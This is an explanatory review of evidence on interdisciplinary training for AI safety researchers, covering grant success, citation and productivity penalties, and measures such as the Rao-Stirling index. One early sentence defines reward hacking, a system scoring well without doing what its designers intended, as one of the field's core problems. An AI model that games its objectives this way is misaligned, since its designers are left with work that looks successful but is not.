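# Interdisciplinary training and AI safety: effects on research and on careers

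## What interdisciplinary training is and how its results are measured

Organisations that fund research on AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, have to decide what kind of researcher to support. They can fund interdisciplinary training, a programme that deliberately teaches people to work in more than one discipline, at doctoral level or later. Or they can pay specialists to work together while each stays in their own discipline. A student who wants to enter the field faces much the same choice, but has more at stake because they have only one career, while a funder spreads its risk over dozens of people.

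The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has mostly backed specialists. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a £27 million fund that received more than 800 applications and supports 60 projects from mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other subjects. One grant went to economists at Yale and MIT, who will apply the economics of rules and incentives to controlling AI systems. Economics remains their home discipline, the one in which they trained and in which a university would normally hire them. The fund has since closed to applications, and according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. For students, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing, but no tuition or living stipend.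 A fellow therefore still needs a university place and other income, which in practice usually means finding a department willing to accept them as its own student.

AI safety draws on several disciplines besides computer science. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that highly capable AI could be catastrophic for humanity. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned those worries into a technical agenda of five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted), human oversight of systems too capable to check easily, safe exploration, and robustness in situations unlike the training data. Alignment, a central part of the field, also involves psychology, because it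 asks how to build AI that follows human intent. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell made roughly this case in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports experiments on groups of AI systems and concludes that controlling such groups will take sociology, behavioural psychology and the study of institutions as well as computer science.

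If all of that is right, the field needs several disciplines, but that doesn't settle whether one person should train in two of them. A better argument for training comes from *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review that identifies translating ideas between domains as the main barrier to cooperation. Translating requires someone who knows both domains, though the field may not need many such people.

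### Collaboration, breadth and change of field

People use the word "interdisciplinary" for at least three things. A psychologist who designs experiments with a machine-learning colleague is collaborating, and each of them keeps their home discipline. A psychologist who learns to train models and still runs experiments on people has breadth. A psychologist who gives up psychology to build models has changed field, which some researchers call a pivot, and may end up as specialised as before.

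All three can count as interdisciplinary research, which combines the methods, concepts or data of two or more disciplines in one piece of work. They can also be hard to separate in real programmes. *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, mentions some fellows who moved into entirely new areas and others who extended their earlier work. The same three-month fellowship could therefore be a pivot for one fellow and add a little breadth for another.

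The measured effect on citations depends on whether a paper mixes authors' disciplines, topics or both. Petersen, Ahmed and Pavlidis (2021), in *Grand challenges and emergent modes of convergence science*, examined 655,386 papers by brain scientists. They classified each paper by its authors' departments and by the topics in its index terms, then compared citations, controlling for each researcher's fixed characteristics. Papers whose authors came from several disciplines received 8.6% more citations than single-discipline papers, papers that mixed topics received 5.9% more, and papers that did both received 16% more. The researchers then looked only at the widest gap, from psychology, neuroscience and medicine to engineering and informatics, which is about as close as brain science comes to the mixture in AI safety. Mixed teams on mixed topics still gained 5.2%. Authors who mixed distant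 topics without colleagues from the other discipline did worse than authors who stayed within one field.

Petersen and colleagues assigned every author to a single discipline based on department, so their data can't show an author's breadth. A psychologist with two years of training in informatics looks the same in the data as one with none. The finding is evidence against moving into a distant subject on one's own, but it doesn't show how people do after being taught that subject properly.

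Collaboration between fields may not happen. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and on AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies fairness and present harms and draws more on social theory. About 83% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two communities. The split is less complete than it appears from these figures, because the papers were sorted by keyword and about half of the researchers with two or more papers had matches in both categories. Still, a small number of people provide most of the connections between the two fields, and a funder might reasonably want to produce more of them.

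The National Academies' *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005) is an early and influential account of the drawbacks of interdisciplinary training for a researcher's career. It recommends deep training in two or more disciplines and describes the postdoctoral years as often the best time to get it. It also warns that learning a second field can lower a young researcher's apparent output and make a faculty post harder to find. It acknowledges that much of this material is anecdotal, so it is worth looking for measurements.

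### Proposals, papers and people

Researchers have measured the interdisciplinarity of proposals, papers and people. For a proposal, the usual outcome is whether a funder pays for the proposed work. For a paper, the outcome is acceptance by a journal or later citation. For a person, it might be the number of papers published, a first job, or the wait for a tenure-track post, which is a university post that leads after review to a permanent professorship.

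Much of the large-scale evidence concerns papers rather than the people training programmes produce, because papers are far easier to collect. Inferring a researcher's breadth from a paper's is risky, since a paper that draws on five disciplines may have five narrow authors. Abramo, D'Angelo and Zhang (2018), in *A comparison of two approaches for measuring interdisciplinary research output*, studied 43,667 publications from Italy, where every professor belongs to exactly one of 370 official fields. They compared the mix of fields among each paper's authors with the mix in its reference list. The two generally rose together, with noticeable exceptions among individual papers. The author-based measure could never count a single-author paper as interdisciplinary, however widely that author had trained.

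Whether interdisciplinarity appears to help or hurt a manuscript can depend on which part of it is measured. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, analysed 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals, mostly in the physical sciences. They scored the mix of disciplines in the references separately from the mix in the title and abstract. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between manuscripts) in the references score was associated with a 0.9 percentage-point higher chance of acceptance, while the same increase in the title and abstract score was associated with a 1.2-point lower chance. Studies of proposals usually rely on the fields that applicants declare, which are as visible to a reviewer as a title, while studies of papers often rely on references. Xiang and colleagues think this difference explains part of the disagreement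 in the literature, and it would explain how grant studies can find penalties where citation studies find rewards.

### The Rao-Stirling index

To put a number on a reference list, many studies use the Rao-Stirling index. The statistician C. R. Rao proposed it in 1982 for mathematical biology, and Andrew Stirling suggested it in 2007 as a general measure of diversity in science and technology, a history that *Journal Maps, Interactive Overlays, and the Measurement of Interdisciplinarity* (2013) recounts. The formula is

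$$\Delta = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i \, p_j \, d_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of the references that belong to disciplines $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two disciplines, from 0 for identical to 1 for as different as possible. The sum runs over ordered pairs, so it counts each pair of disciplines twice, for example once as machine learning with psychology and once as psychology with machine learning.

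Three invented papers show how it behaves.

| References | Distance | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half machine learning, half psychology | 0.8 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 90% machine learning, 10% psychology | 0.8 | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.144 |
| Half machine learning, half statistics | 0.2 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |

The index rises with the number of disciplines, how evenly the references are spread among them, and how far apart they are. Rafols and Meyer (2009), in *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity*, call these properties variety, balance and disparity. The scale runs from 0 to 1, but a paper that draws on two disciplines can't score above 0.5, so a paper that scores 0.40 is very mixed. Leahey (2018), in *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research*, reports her results for a rise of 0.10, which is the difference between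 a pure machine-learning paper and one that takes half its references from statistics. Some authors write the index as one minus a sum of similarities, which gives the same number. Interdisciplinary distance (IDD), a related score, applies the idea to grant proposals.

The weak point is $d_{ij}$, because someone has to decide how far, say, psychology is from machine learning. Rafols and Meyer call this choice "inevitably value laden", and it can greatly change the results. When *Indicators of the Interdisciplinarity of Journals* (2010) ranked 8,207 journals using two different distance measures, the two rankings were not positively correlated. *Interdisciplinarity and research on local issues* (2013) adds that a single article's score is too noisy to rely on, so only averages over many papers deserve much attention.

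It is also unclear whether one number should combine variety, balance and disparity. Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este (2015), in *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, examined them separately and found that variety was associated with more citations, and balance and disparity with fewer. Authors can also cite psychology in an introduction without using any in their research. Wang and Schneider (2018), in *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures*, reviewed the available measures and found that those supposedly measuring the same thing gave surprisingly different results. They urged great caution in using any of them for policy.

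### What citations miss, and who bears the cost

A citation shows that a later author found a paper worth mentioning, which is some evidence of influence. Citations are a popular measure because they are easy to count. But studies reviewed in *Does evaluative scientometrics lose its main focus on scientific quality* found that researchers also use work they rarely or never cite, and *Negotiating knowledge* notes that some highly original work is not recognized for a long time. A study that counts citations after three years will miss such late recognition.

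Interdisciplinary work probably suffers more from this than other work. People outside universities often judge its value, according to *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022), and they seldom write papers. If an experiment on human judgement led an AI company to change how it supervises its models, the benefit could be large even if no paper cited the experiment. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues add that unorthodox approaches tend to sit at the edge of a field, where few people cite them. High citation counts may reward steady progress more than new directions.

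Even if citations measured value perfectly, a programme could be good for science and bad for the people in it. Readers of an interdisciplinary paper get the result, but its author has to spend months learning a second literature, finding a common vocabulary with colleagues and explaining the work to sceptical reviewers. Leahey found that scientists at American research centres published fewer papers when their work was more interdisciplinary, though those papers drew more citations. Their citations also varied more, with more papers cited heavily and more cited rarely. A funder with sixty grants can tolerate that variance, but a postdoctoral researcher whose one big project fails may not get another.

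Universities make the conflict worse. Fontana, Iori and colleagues describe researchers who need interdisciplinary work to win funding but are then evaluated by disciplinary standards. If interdisciplinary work benefits the field at the individual's expense, too few people will volunteer, and a funder who wants more of them has to compensate them, for example with longer stipends or secure posts, instead of merely praising the work.

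### Selection effects and survivorship

A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that comes from who enters a programme rather than from what the programme does. If a fellowship's graduates publish twice as much as other researchers of their age, the fellowship may have taught them a great deal, but it may also have picked people who would have published that much anyway. Selection can also bias results in the other direction. If people tend to change field when their old work is going badly, their later troubles will look like an effect of the change.

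Statistical controls can account only for recorded differences between people, such as age, university or earlier publications. Ambition and dissatisfaction are rarely recorded. Random assignment would solve this problem, but hardly any funders allocate doctoral places by lottery. The next best method is often to compare people who entered a programme with applicants who narrowly missed it.

Survivorship is selection at the end of the process, when only the successes remain to be studied. Suppose journals receive 100 interdisciplinary manuscripts and 100 ordinary ones with the same range of quality, and accept the best 20 of the first group and the best 40 of the second. The published interdisciplinary papers will be better on average, and will probably draw more citations, purely because journals held them to a higher standard. Anyone who studied only published papers would report a benefit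 from interdisciplinary work and miss the higher rejection rate that caused it.

Xiang and colleagues obtained rejected manuscripts for this reason, but their data are still incomplete. Their scores required a record in OpenAlex, an open database of publications, and their analysis covers 128,950 of 224,259 submissions. Manuscripts that never appeared anywhere are the most likely to be missing. Leahey's sample leaves out scientists who never published, because a person without papers has no score. Histories of whole programmes have the same gap. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues point to two failed efforts within the Rockefeller Foundation, in human biology in the 1920s and human ecology in the 1940s, and suspect that such failures get less attention than breakthroughs.

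### Odds and hazards

Studies of grants and jobs often report odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 20% chance of a grant is odds of 0.25, or one success for every four failures. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. A ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same odds, and a ratio below 1 means the first group has lower odds.

Readers easily mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities. If the success rate is 20%, an odds ratio of 0.5 lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.125 and the probability of success to about 11%. The same odds ratio lowers an 80% success rate to 67%. Small effects can also sound larger than they are. The 1.2-percentage-point drop in acceptance that Xiang and colleagues found for mixed topics corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.95.

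The hazard is the rate at which an event, such as getting a tenure-track post or leaving academia, happens among people who have not yet experienced it. A hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by another's. If 10% of the specialists still looking for a post find one each year, and the hazard ratio for interdisciplinary graduates is 0.8, then about 8% of the interdisciplinary graduates still looking find one each year. At those rates, 41% of the specialists and 34% of the interdisciplinary graduates have a post after five years. This method can include people who are still searching when a study ends, whereas a simple average of waiting times would have to leave them out. The ratio alone does not show how common the event is, because yearly rates of 4% and 5% would also give 0.8.

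## Grant applications to the Australian Research Council

Interdisciplinary researchers have long complained that funders reject their proposals more often than other people's. This was hard to check, because most studies of grants had only the published lists of winners or a small sample of proposals. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, obtained data on all 18,476 proposals, successful or not, submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. The programme is a single national competition for fundamental research in all subjects, although most medical research and most work with industry goes to other schemes. It funds roughly 15 to 20% of proposals each year.

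### From biodiversity to grant proposals

The three researchers are biologists, and they took their measure, phylogenetic species evenness, from conservation. It rises when individuals are spread evenly over the species and when those species are distant relatives. An ecologist who compares two nature reserves only by counting species can miss important differences, because ten species of beetle represent less of the tree of life than ten species that include beetles, birds and ferns, and because one species may make up nearly all the animals in a reserve.

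Bromham and colleagues replaced the species with fields of research and the evolutionary tree with Australia's official classification of fields. Every applicant must choose at least one of 1,238 field codes and assign a percentage to each code chosen. The codes are nested. For example, Phylogeny and Comparative Analysis is one of 12 fields in the group Evolutionary Biology, which is one of nine groups in the division Biological Sciences. Two fields count as closely related if they are in the same group and distantly related if they are in different divisions, so a project that combines biology and art scores higher for interdisciplinarity than one that combines biochemistry and genetics.

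The result is the interdisciplinary distance, or IDD. In the notation of the Rao-Stirling index, the biologists' metric is

$$\text{IDD} = \frac{n}{n-1} \sum_{i \neq j} p_i \, p_j \, d_{ij}$$

where $n$ is the number of codes, and the shares and distances now refer to field codes instead of the disciplines in a reference list. A proposal with one code scores 0. The fraction in front removes the ceiling that keeps a two-discipline paper at or below 0.5 on the Rao-Stirling index. An even split between machine learning and psychology, at a distance of 0.8, has a Rao-Stirling score of 0.40 but an IDD of 0.80, so scores on the two scales aren't comparable.

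The distances are again the weak point, because two fields can be in different divisions even when their researchers work together every day. Bromham and colleagues suggest that a funder could instead build the tree from the codes that applicants tend to choose together, which would measure how unusual a combination is. To check the score, they also looked at proposals with terms such as "interdisciplinary" or "cross-disciplinary" in the title or summary. These proposals had higher IDD scores and also had lower success rates.

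### The size of the penalty

Bromham and colleagues fitted a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, which gave this line:

$$\text{success} = \text{logit}^{-1}(-1.35506 - 0.40268 \times \text{IDD})$$

The inverse logit, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| IDD | Calculation | Chance of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / (1 + e^1.355) | 20.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 / (1 + e^1.556) | 17.4% |
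| 1 | 1 / (1 + e^1.758) | 14.7% |

About 205 of every 1,000 proposals at the narrowest extreme would win a grant, compared with about 147 of every 1,000 at the broadest, an odds ratio of 0.67. That is a serious disadvantage, but few applicants choose between the two extremes. Broadening a project from an IDD of 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the chance of winning a grant by about one and a half percentage points, which a better-written proposal could plausibly make up.

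Bromham and colleagues tested whether several factors that might accompany breadth explained the penalty. Team size did not explain it, since proposals with more chief investigators did slightly better and the number of investigators was almost unrelated to IDD (a correlation of 0.09). The type of university did not explain it either. Research-intensive universities won more grants, but their proposals were about as broad as everyone else's, and including the type of institution in the model changed the slope only from −0.40 to −0.39.

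Bromham and colleagues found that breadth hurt proposals in nearly all fields. In mathematics the coefficient was −0.68, which means that the odds of success at an IDD of 1 were roughly half those at an IDD of 0. Differences in success rates between fields would not produce this pattern on their own. If a joint proposal simply had a success rate somewhere between those of its fields, breadth would hurt proposals from successful fields and help those from unsuccessful ones.

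None of these checks measures the quality of the proposals. If broad proposals were less convincing on average, or came from applicants with weaker records, the same pattern would appear even if the review were fair. The study also scores projects rather than people, so it can't show whether interdisciplinary training helps or hurts applicants. Training might reduce the penalty if it teaches people to write interdisciplinary proposals that specialists find credible.

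### Mismatched reviewers or weaker proposals

Bromham and colleagues offer several explanations and don't choose between them. A funder may send an interdisciplinary proposal to reviewers who can judge only part of it. An unusual combination of fields may be harder to justify in a few pages, or may lead to a less focused plan. Collaboration across fields takes time, so applicants may have fewer papers. The proposals may also be worse on average.

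In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, Bammer illustrates her case against the reviewers with a study from her own work, on whether doctors could prescribe pharmaceutical heroin to dependent users. The police feared that the prescriptions would attract users to the area, which they called a "honeypot effect". The study had to address this, though it interested none of the disciplines involved. The study also needed an estimate of the number of heroin users, which was essential but fairly routine demography. Only the economists did work that was new in their own discipline. A demographer reviewing the proposal could reasonably have called the demography dull, and a philosopher might have said much the same about the ethics.

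Bammer adds that such reviewers are badly placed to judge how a team chose its disciplines and how it will combine their results, though these choices often determine whether an interdisciplinary project succeeds. The argument also applies to AI safety. An experiment on how people judge an AI system's answers might use standard psychology and an ordinary model, and look unambitious to reviewers from both fields, even if no one in either field had asked the question.

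This explains how a good proposal can be rejected, but doesn't show how often that happens. Bammer accepts that interdisciplinary proposals may be weaker, and thinks that if they are, interdisciplinary researchers should set clearer standards for their own work.

*Partial and particularistic* (Oxley 2025) draws on observations of grant panels at a wide variety of funders and interviews with their members. Individual reviewers tended to assess only part of a proposal and to favour their own way of doing research. Panel discussion could preserve or even strengthen these tendencies, although each member could supply what the others had missed. The study is exploratory and does not measure the size of the effect, but it makes it harder to believe that weak proposals are the whole explanation.

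### Review without disciplinary panels

Interdisciplinary proposals do not do badly under every system of review, as they should if they were simply worse or if reviewers always found them too risky. In *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022) studied COST, a European programme that funds research networks. COST puts all its proposals in one pool instead of dividing them among disciplinary panels. Applicants name up to five research areas, which COST uses to find reviewers with matching expertise. Across 1,928 proposals and 5,330 evaluations from 2015 to 2017, the effect of interdisciplinarity on the score was negligible and not statistically significant. This held across scientific fields and among reviewers with different expertise, and the researchers saw no sign that reviewers were protecting their own fields.

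Seeber (2022), in *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone*, suggests that panels might matter because a proposal combining physics and chemistry has to go to either the physics panel or the chemistry panel. There it competes against single-discipline proposals and departs from the panel's usual goals and methods. It has no such disadvantage in a common pool.

The name "panel-free" is slightly misleading. According to BELSPO (2021), the Belgian federal science office, COST convenes review panels after the remote evaluations to settle disagreements, validate the marks and rank the best proposals, but these panels don't each represent a discipline. This description is a few years later than the proposals in the study, so details may have changed in between.

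COST differs from the Australian programme in other ways that could explain the result. It funds networks, which must have proposers from at least seven countries, and breadth may seem more natural in a network than in a laboratory project. Seeber says further research is needed to show whether the finding holds for national schemes or for grants to individuals and small teams. The study is good evidence that the penalty is not inevitable, but weaker evidence that abolishing disciplinary panels would remove the penalty in Australia.

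### A British experiment with trained assessors

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together Britain's research councils, tried a more thorough change. Applicants with a mixed project normally have to name a lead council that covers at least 51% of it. *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (Davé, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) assesses a £65 million scheme that dropped this rule and accepted only projects that spanned at least two councils. UKRI recruited about 300 assessors from more than 1,300 candidates and trained them to judge interdisciplinary work. Three assessors read each full application and agreed on a single list of questions, so applicants did not have to answer three reviewers who each wanted a different project. After the applicant replied, a panel discussed the application and scored it.

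Davé and colleagues conclude that the pilot met all its objectives, but UKRI was one of the evaluators, and much of the evidence is the opinion of people who took part. Those opinions were mixed on some questions. Among 15 chairs and deputy chairs, 53% agreed that full panel meetings had identified strong interdisciplinary proposals better than an earlier method in which only the chairs met, as did 38% of the 13 observers who moved between panels. Scores spread out more after discussion, so the panels were distinguishing more sharply between proposals, though not necessarily correctly. The winning projects covered more fields than projects funded through the usual route for work that crosses councils, which is unsurprising because the scheme selected for breadth. The pilot did not send the same proposals through ordinary review for comparison, as a proper test would.

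The scheme's records show that, at the outline stage of the second round, panels judged that 96 applications clearly fitted its idea of interdisciplinary research, and rejected 38 of them. In 37 of those cases, the feedback questioned whether the approach was effective and appropriate. So even assessors who were chosen for their sympathy with this kind of work, and trained in it, often found fault with the methods. This suggests that better reviewers would not lead to funding for most of the proposals that fail. It doesn't show that interdisciplinary proposals are worse than others, because rejected single-discipline proposals might attract the same criticism just as often.

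In the first round, the panels put about half of the outlines in the lowest band. They told UKRI that many of these applied a tool, such as AI, to another discipline without integrating the two or benefiting both. Applicants in AI safety could easily make the same mistake, for example by adding a survey to a machine-learning project and presenting it as social science.

Assessors with experience in both the sciences and the social sciences or humanities gave lower scores than those with experience in only one of these areas. Davé and colleagues think these assessors are harder to persuade with general claims about integration. Bammer wanted researchers like these to review applications, and they may well be fairer, but they are unlikely to be lenient.

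The panel closest to AI safety's mix of disciplines combined social science with engineering and the physical sciences. It funded 11 of 187 outlines (5.9%) over the two rounds, compared with 4.7% for the scheme as a whole. With so few awards, the difference means little, but there is no sign that this combination did worse than others. The low rates also show that changing the review process can do little when there isn't enough money.

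UKRI used a lottery to deal with part of that shortage. In the first round it funded the best applications outright, then put the next 27 in random order and had enough money for 18. Because only chance separated the 18 winners from the nine losers, comparing their later work would avoid selection effects, but the groups are far too small to show anything but a very large difference. Larger lotteries would be one of the cheapest ways for a funder to learn whether its grants do any good.

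UKRI has decided not to continue the scheme in its current form and has set up a group to consider which parts of it to use elsewhere. Many applicants had complained that two years of funding was too short to build a collaboration between distant fields.

Other funders have made smaller changes. The Flemish research foundation (FWO) lets applicants choose a separate interdisciplinary panel. According to FWO's *Instruction Clip*, this panel uses three external reviews instead of two and gives interdisciplinarity 20% of the score. In the Netherlands, Schölvinck, Uygun-Tunç and colleagues had a panel reassess four proposals using explicit criteria for interdisciplinary quality (*How qualitative criteria can improve the assessment process of interdisciplinary research proposals*, 2024). The researchers thought the criteria were promising, but four proposals are too few to show whether the criteria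 lead to better decisions.

Oxley found that panel discussion can make bias worse, while Davé and colleagues found that it helps. The most likely explanation is that the effect depends more on who is on the panel than on the discussion itself. Specialists who share a discipline may reinforce each other's preferences, whereas people with mixed backgrounds have to explain theirs. An AI safety funder that already puts computer scientists and psychologists on the same panel may have avoided much of the Australian problem, provided that each group is willing to take the other's objections seriously.

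### Funding over a longer career

A lower chance of funding for each proposal need not mean less money over a career. Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021), in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance*, studied 44,419 grants from the seven British research councils between 2006 and 2018. They compared researchers who had won grants from at least two councils with researchers funded by only one. They matched 709 pairs who were similar in 2006–2010 on eight measures, including their university's rank, the number and size of their grants, and their papers and citations, then followed both groups from 2011 to 2018.

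The researchers with grants from several councils went on to win 0.23 more grants each, or about one extra grant for every four people. Their grants also ranked 3.35 percentile points higher in size among those from the same council and year. Both effects are modest. In a separate comparison of 958 pairs, the papers of such researchers ranked an average of 3.65 percentile points lower for citations within five years of publication. Sun and colleagues suggest that interdisciplinary researchers may be late bloomers who get better at attracting money over time.

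This doesn't contradict the Australian result, because Sun and colleagues had no data on rejected proposals. Their interdisciplinary researchers may have applied more often and been rejected more often. They may also have had an advantage that has little to do with the quality of their research, since someone known to two councils can apply to both. They may not have written mixed proposals, either. A researcher who wins one grant for pure biology and another for pure engineering counts as interdisciplinary in the British data, but each proposal could have an IDD of 0 in the Australian data. Writing separate proposals for each field might be a sensible strategy for someone trained in two disciplines, who can write a proposal that specialists in either would recognise as belonging to their field.

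The British result is less encouraging for students than for established researchers. Most of the councils' schemes require the lead applicant to hold a permanent post, so nearly everyone in the comparison had already got through the hardest part of an academic career.

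## Papers and citations of scientists at American research centres

A researcher who wants the kind of permanent post British councils require has to publish first, and interdisciplinary researchers seem to publish less. The main measurement comes from Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, which *Administrative Science Quarterly* published in 2017. They collected about 32,000 articles by 854 of the scientists at 52 American university research centres that work with industry and receive money from the National Science Foundation. They scored each article's reference list with a form of the Rao-Stirling index and averaged the scores for each scientist. They compared these averages with the number of papers each scientist had published by 2005 and the citations those papers had received by 2010.

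### The size of the penalty

A scientist whose average score was 0.10 higher had published about 7.7% fewer papers, after controls for age, university, journals and field. This difference in output is called the productivity penalty. In this group, 0.10 is one standard deviation, or the gap between a typical scientist and a noticeably broader one. Among scientists with the same number of papers, one whose score was 0.10 higher had about 6.9% more citations.

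The drop in papers slightly more than cancels the 6.9% gain in citations, because fewer papers leave others less to cite. In Leahey and colleagues' model, 1% fewer papers goes with about 1.27% fewer citations, so 7.7% fewer papers goes with about 9.8% fewer citations. They therefore report a slightly negative total effect on citations.

Scientists at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity were predicted to have 24 papers and 297 citations, compared with 26 papers and 253 citations at the 20th percentile. But these are averages for groups that differ in other ways too. For example, the more interdisciplinary scientists tended to publish in higher-impact journals, which would bring them citations anyway. A student who becomes more interdisciplinary therefore shouldn't expect the same difference in papers and citations.

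To check for a selection effect, Leahey and colleagues compared each scientist's more interdisciplinary years with the same scientist's less interdisciplinary ones. The penalty remained but was much smaller, at about 1.4% fewer papers in a year when the average score was 0.10 higher. This comparison could miss losses in output that spread over several years, since someone may spend one year learning a method and publish the results three years later. Still, it suggests that part of the 7.7% penalty comes from differences between the scientists who do more interdisciplinary work and those who do less. The citation gain was less affected. Among papers by the same scientist, a score 0.10 higher went with about 4.7% more citations.

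The sample is also older and more productive than American scientists in general, with an average of 24 years since the doctorate. The penalty still appeared among the youngest fifth, so it isn't limited to late careers.

### Slow production or rejection

Fewer papers could mean that interdisciplinary researchers produce them more slowly, or that journals reject more of their work. A funder would want to know which, because training might speed up the research but would help less with unsympathetic reviewers.

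Leahey and colleagues used unpublished manuscripts to test whether reviewers were blocking interdisciplinary work. If so, papers that never reached a journal should be more interdisciplinary than those that did. They searched arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before review, and found 220 manuscripts by 63 of the scientists in their sample. These were more interdisciplinary than the same scientists' 3,983 published articles. But the average manuscript dated from 2009 and the average article from 1997, and science had become more interdisciplinary in between. So they also compared the manuscripts that had later appeared in a journal with those that hadn't. The ones that had were slightly more interdisciplinary, the opposite of what rejection should have produced, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054).

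The test is clever but provides only weak evidence. It covers 63 of the 854 scientists, and the counts don't add up: 122 published and 115 unpublished manuscripts make 237, not 220. Some authors may never have submitted their manuscripts, and the test misses projects that people abandoned before posting anything. A separate check found no relation between a paper's score and its time under review, but it used 711 published articles from two journals with similar average scores (0.64 and 0.59).

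Xiang and colleagues later provided better evidence by comparing rejected and accepted manuscripts. Those with broader references were slightly more likely to be accepted. Leahey and colleagues also scored references, so rejection probably isn't the main reason for the penalty, at least in the physical sciences.

The remaining explanation is the work itself. In a later summary, Leahey attributes most of the penalty to the early stages, when authors plan a project, learn unfamiliar concepts and techniques, and try to understand each other. The penalty was smaller for scientists who kept working with the same co-authors, which supports this explanation. If so, a grant that lasts long enough for a psychologist and a computer scientist to write a second and third paper together should get more out of the effort they put into the first. A survey covering 68 papers also linked interdisciplinary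 work to less clear and more difficult communication, but none of its results were significant at the 5% level.

The distance between fields seems to matter too. When Leahey and colleagues replaced the index with a plain count of the fields a scientist had cited, the penalty turned into a gain. They infer that combining distant fields takes time that drawing on many neighbouring ones doesn't. This is plausible, but the count covers all of a scientist's papers, so it rises almost automatically with the number of papers. The same problem weakens their finding that scientists who write separate papers in different disciplines are more productive.

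### Scholars who trained in a second field

None of this measures training, and the closest evidence comes from Leahey and David McBee's interviews with humanities scholars who already had tenure in one field and used a Mellon Foundation "New Directions" fellowship to train formally in another. Almost 80% agreed that interdisciplinary work takes longer, and almost half mentioned lower output. Almost 90% found it hard to frame their research for a new audience. One expected to wait a few more years for promotion to full professor. Another, who worked on both Russian and Jewish history, had feared for years that historians in each field would dismiss the work as belonging to the other.

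A prestigious fellowship and proper training didn't remove the disadvantages of entering a second field, even for people whose jobs were safe. The interviews can't show whether training reduced those disadvantages, because they didn't include scholars who had entered a second field without a fellowship. Most of the fellows also wrote alone, and a collaborator from the new field might have spared them some of the trouble.

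The penalty also depends on the home discipline. In Leahey and colleagues' data, it nearly disappeared in fields that were one standard deviation more interdisciplinary than average. They suggest that such fields may train people better for mixed work or review it more sympathetically. They also report a significant penalty for electrical engineers and none for life scientists, but this comparison is less convincing because the two estimates are identical. The estimate for life scientists is just much less precise, since the sample included only 78 of them. An article in Information Matters describes a similar pattern for citations. In mathematics and chemistry, where interdisciplinary work is rare, interdisciplinary papers need a broader base of knowledge to be cited as often as other papers, while in psychology and biology they can do well with shorter reference lists.

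### Citation lag

Interdisciplinary papers may also have a longer citation lag, which is the delay before a paper collects most of its citations. Wang, Thijs and Glänzel (2015), in *Interdisciplinarity and Impact*, studied this lag in 646,669 journal articles from 2001. They separated variety (how many disciplines an article cites), balance (how evenly it cites them) and disparity (how far apart they are), and compared articles only with others in the same journal. They counted citations up to the end of 2003 and up to the end of 2013. The table gives the change in citations for an increase of one standard deviation in each measure.

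| | Citations by end of 2003 | Citations by end of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | −1.3% | +1.5% |
| Balance | no significant effect | −2.5% |
| Disparity | −2.4% | +5.8% |

In 2003, the articles that combined distant fields had fewer citations than the others, but ten years later they had more. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found that disparity was associated with fewer citations. The table shows that the sign of this effect can depend on how long researchers wait before counting citations.

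Balance didn't help in either period. The most successful articles drew mainly on one discipline and borrowed from others. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether evenly mixed articles fail to combine their sources usefully or whether specialists fail to see the articles' value. *Patterns of diversity in biomedical coauthorships* looks at co-authors' expertise instead of references, and also finds lower impact where balance is high. Impact is lower where disparity is high too, so bringing together people from distant backgrounds may be harder than citing distant work. These results mildly favour researchers who keep a main discipline and borrow from a second over those who divide themselves equally between two, though a paper's reference list is only indirect evidence about its author's training.

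The lag is real, but it's smaller than one might expect from the change of sign. Wang and colleagues gave each article a delay score:

$$\text{delay} = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{C_i}{C_n}$$

Here $C_i$ is the total number of citations by year $i$, and $n$ is 13. An article that gets all its citations in the first year scores 0, and one that gets the same number every year scores 0.5. The average citation arrives in year $1 + 12 \times \text{delay}$. An increase of one standard deviation in disparity raised the score by 0.0099, which delays the average citation by about six weeks. The same increase in variety delayed it by about two weeks.

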